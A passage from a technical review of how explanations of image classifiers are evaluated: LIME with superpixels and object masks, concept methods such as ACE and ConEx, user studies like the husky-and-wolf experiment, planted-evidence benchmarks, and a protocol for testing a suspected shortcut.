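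These results show that the highlighted regions contain much of the evidence the classifier needs, but they don't identify that evidence, because a region covering the whole car passes every test that the badge alone would pass. The sister network adds little here, since two similar networks trained on the same kind of photographs could easily have learned to rely on the same badge.

Scoring explanations by their overlap with the object can favour methods that outline objects, even when the classifier relies on something else. Rashid and colleagues reply that this can't introduce a bias because every method faces the same test, but using the same test for every method doesn't remove the advantage. In discussing the facial attributes, they acknowledge that the network probably uses more of the face than the outlined hair or eyeglasses. On one of the vision transformers, they treat ShapBPT's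 focus on the object as an advantage over the other methods, which give weight to the background. If that network uses the background, the other methods' maps are more accurate.

Refinement is the better answer. ShapBPT can keep dividing the car until the badge has its own region, if the badge differs in colour from the bodywork and there are enough classifier calls. DSEG-LIME's second round can do the same for parts large enough to keep their masks. This helps when the classifier relies on part of an object, as the striped parts of the zebra cross suggest. It doesn't help with properties that run through the whole object, such as a tiger's colour and stripes, because every piece has both until the pieces are smaller than the stripes.

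## Studies with people

Researchers replaced superpixels with object masks largely because they expected people to understand the masks better. Studies with people have measured understanding in at least four ways: whether people can name a region, whether the region matches an area that an expert marked, which explanation people prefer, and whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's output or notice that the classifier is unreliable.

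The answers can differ widely. For the classifier that responds only to a car maker's badge, one explanation might highlight the whole car and another only the badge.

| Question | Whole car highlighted | Only the badge highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Can people name the region? | Yes, "car" | Yes, if they recognise the badge |
| How much does it overlap with an expert's outline of the car? | 1 | 0.01 |
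| Which looks like a better explanation of "car"? | Probably this one | |
| What will people expect for a car without a badge? | "Car", which is wrong | Not "car", which is right |

An explanation that highlights the whole car does well on the first three questions but fails the fourth, the only one whose answer depends on the classifier.

### Concepts from many photographs

A patch of brown fur may be unrecognisable by itself but obvious next to ten similar patches. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method, ACE, to address this. ACE collects similar regions from many photographs of one class and shows them together as a "concept". A concept should be meaningful (different people associate similar meanings with it), coherent (its examples look alike) and important to the classifier's prediction.

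ACE starts with 50 photographs of a class, such as police vans. SLIC divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to capture whole objects, and the finer ones capture parts and textures. This gives 145 overlapping segments per photograph and 7,250 for the class.

ACE then enlarges each segment to the normal input size, fills the rest of the picture with grey, and runs each one through the network separately. It records the network's activations at a late layer and counts two segments as similar if the straight-line distance between their activations is small. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3 and chose the layer as a compromise, because earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures and later ones are better for comparing objects.

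K-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters, and ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre. It then drops clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs. For example, many patches of the same lawn in one picture would form a cluster, but we would learn little from them about police vans in general. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments (about 14%) remain.

Finally, each remaining cluster gets a TCAV score, from an earlier method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Let $v$ be a direction in the space of activations that points towards the concept's examples. Let $a(x)$ be the activations for a complete photograph $x$, and $h$ the class's score as a function of those activations. With $X$ as the set of photographs of the class,

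$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\bigl|\{x \in X : \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\bigr|}{|X|}.$$

The product is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the class's score. If this happens for 45 of 50 photographs of police vans, the concept scores 0.9. The size of the rise doesn't affect the concept's score, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph would score 1. Unlike a region score, the result describes a whole class. Computing it also requires access to the network's internal values.

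Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the tyres and police logo were important, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48, so relying on jerseys made sense. LIME might highlight a jersey in one photograph, but a user would have to examine many explanations to find that jerseys matter for the whole class.

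### Odd-one-out and naming tests

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the first two requirements with 30 participants. In the odd-one-out test, each question showed six image segments, one of which didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand. On average, participants answered 14.9 of the ACE questions and 14.6 of the hand-labelled questions correctly. Guessing would give an average of 2.5 on each set.

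In the second test, participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class, each with its original photograph, and were asked which set was more meaningful. They chose the concept in an average of 14.3 of 15 questions. They then described their choice in one word. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". On average, 56% of participants used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the descriptions.

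The naming test measures meaningfulness most directly, and it produced the weakest results. "Person" and "face" are both reasonable names for the same segments, but only "person" would lead someone to expect the concept in a photograph taken from behind. The near-perfect scores on the other two tasks mainly show that the segments in a cluster resemble each other. People can find the odd one out among six wallpaper samples without knowing what the patterns depict, and four similar patches look more orderly than four unrelated ones.

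The participants also judged only clusters that ACE had selected. LIME can't discard most of a photograph's regions, so the results are weak evidence of how recognisable LIME's superpixels are.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts' importance on 1,000 other photographs from the same classes. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. They also pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still gave the correct label to more than 80% of these collages. For example, it recognized a zebra from pieces of striped skin.

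The collages are better evidence of vocabulary match than any agreement among participants, because they test the network's response directly. They show that, for some classes, the network doesn't need the parts to be arranged correctly. But they can't separate the effects of properties that occur together in every scrap, such as the zebra's stripes and colours.

### The trouble with isolated segments

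Surrounding a segment with grey can cause missingness bias, so two segments could be clustered together because both are long and thin, whatever they show. Enlarging segments causes a similar problem, since a small eye and a large wheel can fill the same space. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with networks that are robust to changes in size and proportions.

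Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *ConEx*, arguing that filling the area around a segment with a flat colour contaminates the segment's activations. Their method sends the whole photograph through a convolutional network together with a mask of the segment, and keeps only activations from inside the mask at every layer. At the first layer only, it gives pixels just outside the boundary the average colour of their visible neighbours, so that the boundary doesn't distort the result. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) also uses a special masking technique to reduce the noise from traditional masking.

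The odd-one-out results suggest that the problem is not severe for ACE's clusters, because people would probably have found the clusters harder to tell apart if they mostly reflected the segments' outlines. The TCAV scores are more open to doubt, because ACE estimates the direction $v$ from fragments on grey and then applies it to complete photographs. Part of $v$ may represent the grey surroundings, and testing whether people recognise the fragments would not detect this.

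### Recognising a concept and telling it from others

Elisha and colleagues compared ACE with ConEx and an older method, Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), in a study with 58 people. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class. The researchers also recorded the percentage of concepts that people found recognisable.

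| Result | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (20% by guessing) | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Recognisable concepts | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |

People recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, though this difference could be due to chance. But they matched MCD's concepts far less often, probably in part because several concepts of a class can look alike. If three of the five candidates for a bird show parts of its head, people may recognise all three and still not know which one the highlighted area represents. Participants' descriptions of different concepts were also most alike for MCD, which fits this explanation.

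ConEx has an advantage on such tests because its concepts start out as words. A language model lists attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears". A segmentation network then searches for them in photographs of the class, and ConEx drops any attribute that appears in fewer than 15% of the photographs. The remaining concepts are easy to name, but ConEx can't include a texture that has no name, even if the classifier depends on it.

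Elisha and colleagues endorse the view that faithful explanations are also easier to understand, and the results fit it. ConEx did best both in this study and on automatic tests such as insertion and deletion. But the study compared only three methods, which differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence for a general link.

### Matching an expert's marking

For medical images, researchers often compare the highlighted area with one that a person has marked as relevant. Schallner and colleagues did this for the four usual superpixel algorithms. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in photographs of blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. They selected 100 photographs of infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite, and the network classified 85 of these correctly. For each one, they used the Jaccard index to compare LIME's highest-scoring region with an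 area marked by hand.

| Segmentation | Average Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Compact watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.523 | 0.215 |

Compact watershed came closest to the marking and default quickshift was furthest from it. Schallner and colleagues conclude that the other algorithms suit LIME better than quickshift. But they tuned the others to maximise this score, and quickshift beats Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher when it is tuned too. They don't mention using separate images for tuning and testing, so the settings may fit these 85 photographs better than new ones.

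The best scores are also surprisingly high for such small targets. If someone marks a disc 20 pixels across and the superpixel extends one pixel further on every side, the Jaccard index is only 0.83. To reach 0.98 with the same error, the disc would have to be nearly 200 pixels across, almost the full width of a typical 224-pixel input. Perhaps the calculation also counted background pixels that both the marking and the explanation left out. A tiny region anywhere in the picture would then score well, which would favour compact watershed, whose superpixels Schallner and colleagues describe as very small and even.

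Even if the index of 0.98 were correct, it would not show what the network used. A network with high accuracy on malaria images probably does respond to the parasites, but we expect that because of its accuracy and medical knowledge, not because of the index. If the network relied on the stain's overall tint, a correct explanation would disagree with the marking and score poorly in this comparison. The comparison also leaves out the 15 infected cells that the network missed, where a doctor would most want to know what went wrong.

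Schallner and colleagues began a second study, on detecting stress in tobacco plants, but stopped because the network reached only 50% accuracy on test images. That network would have been a useful control, because if LIME's regions matched an expert's marking just as well for a network that couldn't do the task, the agreement on the malaria images would mean very little.

### Automatic regions and surgeons' terms

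In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) compared regions with expert knowledge without running LIME. For surgical images, the regions should match the organs that surgeons use to decide where it is safe to cut. For chest X-rays, they should match structures such as the lungs, heart and collarbones.

The alignment of a region $g$ is its Jaccard index with the best-matching expert structure $g^*$. Each pixel gets the average alignment of all regions that contain it, and the FIXScore is the average over the $N$ pixels of the image:

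$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g \in G_i}\max_{g^*}\frac{|g \cap g^*|}{|g \cup g^*|},$$

where $G_i$ is the set of regions that contain pixel $i$. A pixel outside all regions counts as 0.

| Regions | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as one region | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Quickshift pieces merged with a network's help | 0.284 | 0.263 |
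| Watershed | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Quickshift | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Random pixels | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Grid squares | 0.033 | 0.100 |

Object masks do better than superpixels on the surgical images, but quickshift does best on the X-rays. Jin and colleagues write that quickshift beats both watershed and grid squares on the two medical collections, although watershed does slightly better than quickshift on the surgical images in their table.

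The first row shows a weakness of the score. The undivided surgical picture scores higher than every segmentation method, though an explanation with a single region would be useless. In a picture of 100 pixels where an expert has marked one organ of 40 pixels, a perfect outline of the organ scores 0.40, because its 40 pixels get 1 and the other 60 get 0. The undivided picture also scores 0.40, because all 100 pixels get a Jaccard index of 0.4. Cutting the organ into four equal pieces lowers the score to 0.10, even if no piece crosses the outline.

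The FIXScore therefore penalises splitting an organ, which boundary recall and under-segmentation error don't, but it can reward not segmenting the picture at all. This problem would be smaller if experts had marked every part of the picture, because only a perfect segmentation would then score 1. The score also differs little between methods on a third image collection, maps of matter in the universe, where each region should contain only dense clusters or only empty voids. Random pixels score 0.551, quickshift 0.549 and watershed 0.559.

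The expert knowledge is also less direct for the X-rays than for surgery. Surgeons marked the organs, but a pretrained network outlined the structures on the X-rays because Jin and colleagues couldn't find an X-ray collection with both diagnoses and outlines.

Jin and colleagues built their benchmark because experts think in terms such as organs while models typically use low-level features, and they chose tasks where this gap exists. An explanation with a good FIXScore would be easier for a surgeon to discuss, but the model could still be using low-level features.

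### Preference for object outlines

Knab and colleagues asked 87 people to rank LIME explanations of 20 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the network's label and ranked five explanations, each made with a different segmentation method, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Fifty-nine participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 28 were people near the research group.

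| Segmentation | Average rank | Times ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 4.16 | 1,042 |
| Felzenszwalb–Huttenlocher | 3.25 | 253 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 150 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 205 |
| Quickshift | 1.99 | 90 |

Segment Anything won 60% of the 1,740 comparisons, so people prefer object masks on everyday photographs. This supports the claim behind Knab and colleagues' method and *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) that people find individual pixels and arbitrary patches hard to interpret.

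Participants had to rank the pictures by which ones "best explain the concept", a phrase followed in the instructions by the network's label. For a photograph labelled "airplane", the natural choice is the picture with the neatest airplane, which participants could pick without any information about the network. If the network had recognised airplanes by the sky around them, an explanation that highlighted the sky would have been correct but would probably have ranked last.

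The ranking also differs from the automatic results on Knab and colleagues' 100 pictures. Watershed's regions preserved the network's label best, but participants ranked them fourth, possibly because superpixel explanations often showed only fragments of an object. Such fragments may look wrong to people even if they are enough to preserve the label.

People can feel sure they understand an explanation and still be wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people given identical explanations confidently took them as evidence for contradictory conclusions. A preference study can't detect such mistakes because it has no correct answer to compare with people's opinions.

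### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known study with people has a correct answer because the researchers knew what the classifier relied on. For their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a simple linear model that used activations from an early layer of Inception. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

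The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

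| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change in people's beliefs about the classifier, which the preference study didn't measure. Nearly everyone who had missed the flaw found it. The students also became more certain that snow was the deciding factor, which they had earlier mentioned among other guesses.

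However, the study has no comparison group. Twelve students had suspected from the photographs alone that the classifier was using snow, and both of its mistakes fit that pattern. Some of the others might have noticed the pattern without LIME when they examined the same ten photographs again and answered the same questions. A group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from LIME.

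The study also lacks a comparison with a good classifier. People were right to lose trust in this one, but ragged superpixels might lower their trust in any classifier. To show that explanations help people judge when to trust a classifier, a study would need to find that people still trust a good one, or trust it more, after seeing its explanations.

The planted flaw also suited the method unusually well. Snow covers a large, pale area that superpixel algorithms can easily separate from a dark animal, and it has a familiar name. No region could have isolated a slight colour cast, just as none could isolate the sepia tint. The result shows that region-based explanations can expose a flaw that fits inside regions and is easy to name, but not how often real flaws are like this.

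Even in the husky and wolf study, the students may have named something slightly different from what the classifier used. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the cue as snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. A classifier that responds to brightness near the lower edge would also label a husky on pale sand as a wolf. LIME would highlight the same area whether the classifier used snow or brightness, and the evaluators would accept "snow" as correct. But a student who believed the cue was snow would expect the classifier to label the husky on sand correctly.

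### Predicting what the classifier will do

Asking people to predict the classifier's answer would help distinguish snow from brightness as the cue. The same 2016 paper includes a related test with text. Mechanical Turk users, 100 for each condition, compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" with a version trained on cleaned-up posts, and chose which would work better in the real world. The classifier that relied on words like "Posting" was more accurate on the original posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on separate web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%). Each person saw explanations of six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and people were good at choosing the better classifier.

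This test measures whether an explanation leads to a correct decision, regardless of opinions about its appearance. But readers know what words mean, and these classifiers took individual words as their input. Superpixels aren't guaranteed to be meaningful to people or to match the units the model uses, so success with text is weak evidence that superpixel explanations work for images.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a prediction task with photographs. Its explanations are lists of named concepts with weights, and participants use them to guess which type of scene the model predicts. One example photograph shows a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall. Adding up the weights gives 3.78 for "golf course":

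$$-1.94 + 1.85 + 1.03 - 0.87 + 3.71 = 3.78,$$

where the last number is a constant. The same calculation for "street" gives 5.83, so the participant should guess "street". In the actual task, people look at ten photographs, tick the concepts they can see, and then make their guesses. A wrong guess can mean that the explanation misdescribes the model, or that the participant and the explanation disagree about what counts as, say, a wall.

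A heatmap gives people much less to work with because it highlights areas of one photograph without a rule for applying them to the next. Viewers have to supply that rule themselves. If a dog's face is highlighted, one person might expect the classifier to recognise any dog's face, while another might expect it to recognise only faces with the same brown fur. Elisha and colleagues based their matching test partly on prediction tasks, but the correct answer in that test was a concept, not the classifier's output.

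A prediction test for superpixels could show people several photographs with their explanations and then ask them to predict the classifier's answer for a new one. It would need a comparison group that sees the same photographs and labels without highlighting, because people can often guess the answer from the picture alone. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and correctly names the object will predict 90% of its answers. The informative photographs are those that the classifier gets wrong or that separate cues that usually occur together. Ribeiro and colleagues' 60 additional photographs would have suited this purpose. Students could have predicted the classifier's labels for huskies in snow and wolves on grass, before and after seeing the explanations.

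Such a test could also reveal problems that recognisable regions hide. The stripe classifier and the colour classifier get identical explanations for the photograph of a tiger in the snow, so people who see only that explanation have no basis for distinguishing the two. If they are asked about a white tiger, they will be right about one classifier and wrong about the other, so their average accuracy will be 50%, however easily they can name the highlighted regions.

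## Tests in which the model's real evidence is known

In the husky and wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues could tell which students were right because they had deliberately built the classifier to rely on snow. The same method works without participants. Researchers control what a classifier relies on, or establish it independently, then check whether the region scores reflect it.

Passing such a test shows that a method can find this kind of evidence in this kind of model, but the result may not carry over to a model whose evidence is unknown. Researchers must be able to plant the evidence and recognise it afterwards, so they usually choose something compact, strong and easy to separate from its surroundings. A network trained on ordinary photographs may instead combine many weak cues spread across the picture. A failure is often more informative, because a method that misses an obvious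 planted cue will probably miss subtler ones too.

The explanation also has to highlight the planted region more often than it would by chance. An explanation that highlights five of a picture's ten regions will include the planted one half the time even if its scores are random.

### Identification codes on scanned pages

The RVL-CDIP pages that Telnoff and colleagues used to compare segmentations come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and most carry an identification code from the litigation. The codes differ between document types, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut even though they aren't part of what makes a page an invoice or a budget.

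Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found codes on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only features of the codes reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing among the 16 document types. An earlier paper by Larson and colleagues, summarised in ACM's *DocEng '25* (2025), had put the figure at roughly 40%. Both papers report that a state-of-the-art document classifier loses 11 percentage points of accuracy without the codes.

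This is good evidence that classifiers use the codes, and it doesn't depend on any explanation method. But the loss of 11 points understates the share of predictions that the codes influence, because a network without the code can often use the page's layout instead. Telnoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Saifullah and colleagues that puts this share at 25% to 50%.

To see whether LIME finds the shortcut, Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, once with text boxes as regions and once with SLIC superpixels. With text boxes, the code ranked first on 15 pages. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked in the top five on only five of those pages. An analyst who looked only at the top five superpixels would have missed the code on the other ten, where its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71.

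However, the text-box method selected the 15 pages, which puts SLIC at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good methods each rank the code first on 15 pages, but only eight of these pages are the same. Whichever method selected the pages for the comparison would find all 15 codes, and the other would seem to miss seven. The paper doesn't report how often SLIC ranked the code highly on the remaining 45 pages.

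Selection alone probably doesn't explain an average rank of 39, which is what a random order of 77 regions would give. But SLIC's five successes are more than luck. At least one page had 71 or more regions, since one rank was 71, and with that many, a random order would put the code in the top five on about one page in 15.

Telnoff and colleagues blame SLIC's coarse regions, which merge the small code with the surrounding paper and so dilute its importance. But the region scores for Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector fall when a boundary cuts through the shape, not when a region includes extra background, so SLIC's regions may instead have been too small for the codes. In one of Telnoff and colleagues' examples, SLIC divides a code among several regions. They don't explain which region's rank they count when this happens.

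The test also doesn't check directly whether this ResNet-50 used the code on each of these 15 pages. The independent evidence shows only that document classifiers tend to use codes. Larson and Leach found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages, so the network could also have recognised many pages by their overall look, which no single region contains. A stronger test would cover only the code on all 60 pages, keep the pages on which the network's label changes, and compare the two segmentations on those.

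### Objects pasted into scenes

Another way to know the evidence is to train two classifiers on the same pictures for different tasks. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object took up a third to a half of the scene and appeared in a random position. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 pictures, with 1,000 for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene.

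One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Since every object appears in every scene, neither classifier can use the object to guess the scene or the reverse. Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing one or the other:

| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
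| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so each classifier depends almost entirely on its own half of the picture. An explanation of the same photograph should therefore change when the classifier changes. To measure this, Yang and Kim rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and computed

$$G(f_\text{object}) - G(f_\text{scene}),$$

where $G$ is the average heatmap value inside the object's outline. A method that gives the dog 0.8 for both classifiers gets 0, no matter how neatly it outlines the dog. One that gives it 0.6 for the object classifier and 0.1 for the scene classifier gets 0.5. This would catch an explanation that simply highlights whatever looks like an object, which a preference study or a comparison with object outlines would reward.

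The largest differences came from TCAV, the concept method that ACE builds on, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the maps from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, another gradient method, still showed the edges of the dog when the dog hardly mattered to the classifier. Grad-CAM's result is mildly encouraging for methods such as Score-CAM, which take their regions from the same kind of maps.

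In a second experiment, every picture of certain kinds of scene contained a dog, and the number of these kinds varied from one to ten. A dog is stronger evidence of the scene when fewer kinds of scene contain one. Yang and Kim removed the dog from bamboo-forest pictures and took the loss of accuracy as the dog's true importance. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when one to six kinds of scene had a dog, and by at most two points when seven or more did. Yang and Kim describe the loss as generally decreasing, but these figures look more like a single step. A method that could only separate important features from unimportant ones would therefore match them well.

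BAM's published results don't include LIME, KernelSHAP or any other method that hides superpixels. LIME would probably do well if the regions followed the object. Removing the object hardly affects the scene classifier, so LIME should give the object's region a score near zero there. It should give the region a high score for the object classifier, which fails without the object. But a pasted object often has sharper edges than one photographed in its natural surroundings, so superpixel algorithms would separate it from the background more easily than they would a dark dog on a dark sofa.

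The two-classifier design could also improve the identification-code test. Larson and Leach have released versions of RVL-CDIP without the codes. Researchers could train a second ResNet-50 on those, then use LIME to explain both networks' predictions on the same pages, with the codes present and the same regions for each network. If LIME finds the shortcut, the code should score high for the first network and near zero for the second. They would still need to cover the code directly and check that this doesn't change the second network's output, since an unfamiliar mark could affect it too.

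### Birds drawn by a program

Computer-drawn pictures give more control than pasted ones. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduces 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, in which the exact pixels of every part are known. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these parts can't turn it into a valid example of another species.

A drawing program can leave out the tail and show the background behind it. This avoids the worst problem with hiding a region, since it needs no grey patch and no inpainter that might draw a new tail. One can then check the region scores against the change in the classifier's output. One could also compare SLIC's regions with the exact part outlines to see how much of an error comes from badly placed boundaries.

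Removing one part at a time is still a form of occlusion, so it misses parts that can substitute for each other. Detecting them requires removing parts in combination, which is practical for five parts because there are only 32 combinations.

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes, compares only methods that use gradients to score single pixels, according to *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022). It therefore doesn't test superpixel explanations either.

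### Controlled changes to the input

Hoedt and colleagues did test LIME, on ordinary ImageNet networks. They planted the evidence in the photograph and left the classifier alone.

One test uses adversarial examples, which are photographs with small pixel changes that make a network return a wrong label. Each was made by choosing a wrong label at random and repeatedly moving every pixel value a small step in the direction that made this label more likely, within a fixed limit on the total change per pixel. This worked on more than 99% of the 50,000 photographs for each of five networks. The pixel changes caused the wrong label, so a good explanation of that label should highlight the changes that mattered most.

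The pattern covers the whole photograph, so Hoedt and colleagues divided it along the same boundaries as LIME's regions. They added to the original photograph only the pieces from the three regions that LIME ranked highest for the wrong label, and checked whether the label changed again. They used about 5,000 photographs, 512 LIME samples per photograph, and either SLIC superpixels (11 per photograph on average) or a 4 by 4 grid. For comparison, they scored the same regions with integrated gradients, averaging the absolute attributions of the pixels in each region. The table gives the percentage of photographs whose label changed.

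| Network | LIME, SLIC | Integrated gradients, SLIC | LIME, grid | Integrated gradients, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 | 52.2 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| VGG-16 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 27.2 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 37.8 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 13.0 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |

SLIC scores far better than the grid in the table, but the comparison favours it. Three regions are 27% of SLIC's 11 but only 19% of the grid's 16, so the three SLIC regions usually include more of the pattern. Hoedt and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, adding the same percentage of regions for both. LIME still did better with SLIC on all five networks, but the gradient methods did better with the grid. SLIC's advantage for LIME therefore seems real, while its advantage for integrated gradients in the table comes from the number of regions. Even for LIME, part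 of the gain could come from the superpixels' unequal sizes, if LIME tends to choose the large ones.

For comparison, a simple baseline ignores the classifier and picks the regions where the pattern is strongest. On DenseNet-161, only LIME beat this baseline. On AlexNet and Inception v3, all the methods beat it, but only slightly. LIME did worse than the baseline in detecting singing in music recordings, where it needed almost all of the 20 regions to change nearly all predictions and the baseline needed only a fraction of them.

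Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explanation methods struggle to find what matters for a prediction, and that their results disprove the claim that LIME can explain any classifier faithfully. The figures in the table support this less strongly than they seem to, because some photographs may have no three regions whose pieces change the label. With 11 regions, only 165 sets of three are possible, so trying them all would take fewer classifier calls than LIME's 512 and would show the best rate any method could reach.

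A second experiment avoids this problem. Hoedt and colleagues selected pictures in which the strongest piece of the pattern was enough to change the label, added only that piece, and used each method to pick one region. Every method picked the wrong region in most cases, though results were slightly better with SLIC. Choosing at random would succeed about 9% of the time with 11 regions and 6% with 16, so the methods may still have done better than chance, but they did poorly given that the cause lay entirely inside one region.

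The failure may be partly specific to adversarial patterns. They are tuned to one complete picture, and LIME hides about half of it in each sample. If a wrong label depended on the pattern in six of 11 regions, only about eight of the 512 samples (one in 64) would show all six. The single-region pattern also depends on the rest of the photograph, so hiding an unaltered region may also remove the wrong label. That region would then deserve some credit, although the test counts giving it credit as a mistake. Hiding other regions probably interferes less with visible evidence such as snow or a printed code.

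Hoedt and colleagues describe an earlier test by Göpfert and colleagues that confined the pattern to a small area and measured how well each explanation overlapped with it. LIME did best. Hoedt and colleagues object that a concentrated pattern favours concentrated explanations over gradient methods, which spread their scores over the whole picture. Together the two tests show how much LIME's results depend on the form of the planted cue, but neither establishes how often LIME finds ordinary evidence.

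### A protocol for checking an explanation

An analyst with a single classifier and a doubtful heatmap usually has no planted evidence to compare it with. The analyst can still form a hypothesis from the region scores and test it by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a network labels a scanned page "invoice" with probability 0.90, and LIME ranks a printed code in the bottom margin as the most important region.

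The hypothesis should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The network uses the format of the code to recognise invoices" is better than "the bottom margin matters", which fits almost any result, because it predicts what will happen on other pages. The analyst should write the hypothesis down before the next step, along with rival explanations such as the code's position or the dark ink in a white margin, to avoid reading every later result as support.

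The analyst next changes the segmentation, repeating LIME with text boxes, with SLIC at two sizes and with a shifted grid, and then hides the exact outline of the code as one region. If the code scores highly only when its region also includes a nearby signature, the signature may be the real evidence. A low score that appears only when a boundary cuts through the code is weak evidence about the network. This step can rule out interpretations that depend on where the region boundaries fall. Repeating each run with new random samples also shows whether a difference in scores exceeds LIME's sampling noise.

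The code may still matter only because the network responds to the patch that hides it, so the analyst changes the replacement and adds a control. On a printed page, white is a natural replacement and black is not. Covering an equally large strip of blank margin measures the effect of the patch alone. Invented but plausible results might look like this:

| Replacement | Probability of "invoice", code covered | Probability of "invoice", blank strip covered |
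|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The black patch lowers the probability by 0.55 when it covers the code and by 0.20 when it covers an empty area. If the effects of adding the patch and hiding the code are additive, hiding the code accounts for the remaining 0.35, which is also the drop with a white patch. The analyst can therefore reject the idea that the score comes only from black patches. If the drop had disappeared with white, the analyst would have lost the main evidence that the model uses the code.

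So far, the tests show that something inside the code's outline matters. To find out what, the analyst edits one property at a time:

| Edit | Probability of "invoice" |
|---|---|
| Other digits in the same format | 0.88 |
| Same code moved to the top margin | 0.86 |
| Budget-style code in the same place | 0.50 |

With these results, the format of the code matters, but the exact digits and the position hardly do. Dark ink in the margin can't explain the results, because the budget-style code has about as much of it. The analyst should also check that the edited code looks as sharp and as faded as the original, because otherwise the network might be responding to signs of editing.

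The results so far could be specific to one page. The last step is therefore to test perhaps 100 new invoices, selected without looking at their explanations to avoid the selection problem in the identification-code test. The analyst tests each page once with a budget-style code and once, as a control, with a code from another invoice. If the label changes on 30 pages with the budget-style code and on four with the control code, the result supports the hypothesis on pages that weren't used to form it. The 30% estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

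Even then, the result applies only to pages like these. The label didn't change on 70 of the 100 invoices, and the network may have used the layout, the word "invoice" or several cues at once. The protocol can show that a suspected cue matters and roughly how often, but it can't identify everything a network uses.

### Classifiers that decide from segments

If a classifier makes its decision region by region, there's no need to infer afterwards which regions it used. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) built such a classifier, SEG-MIL-CBM, in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*.

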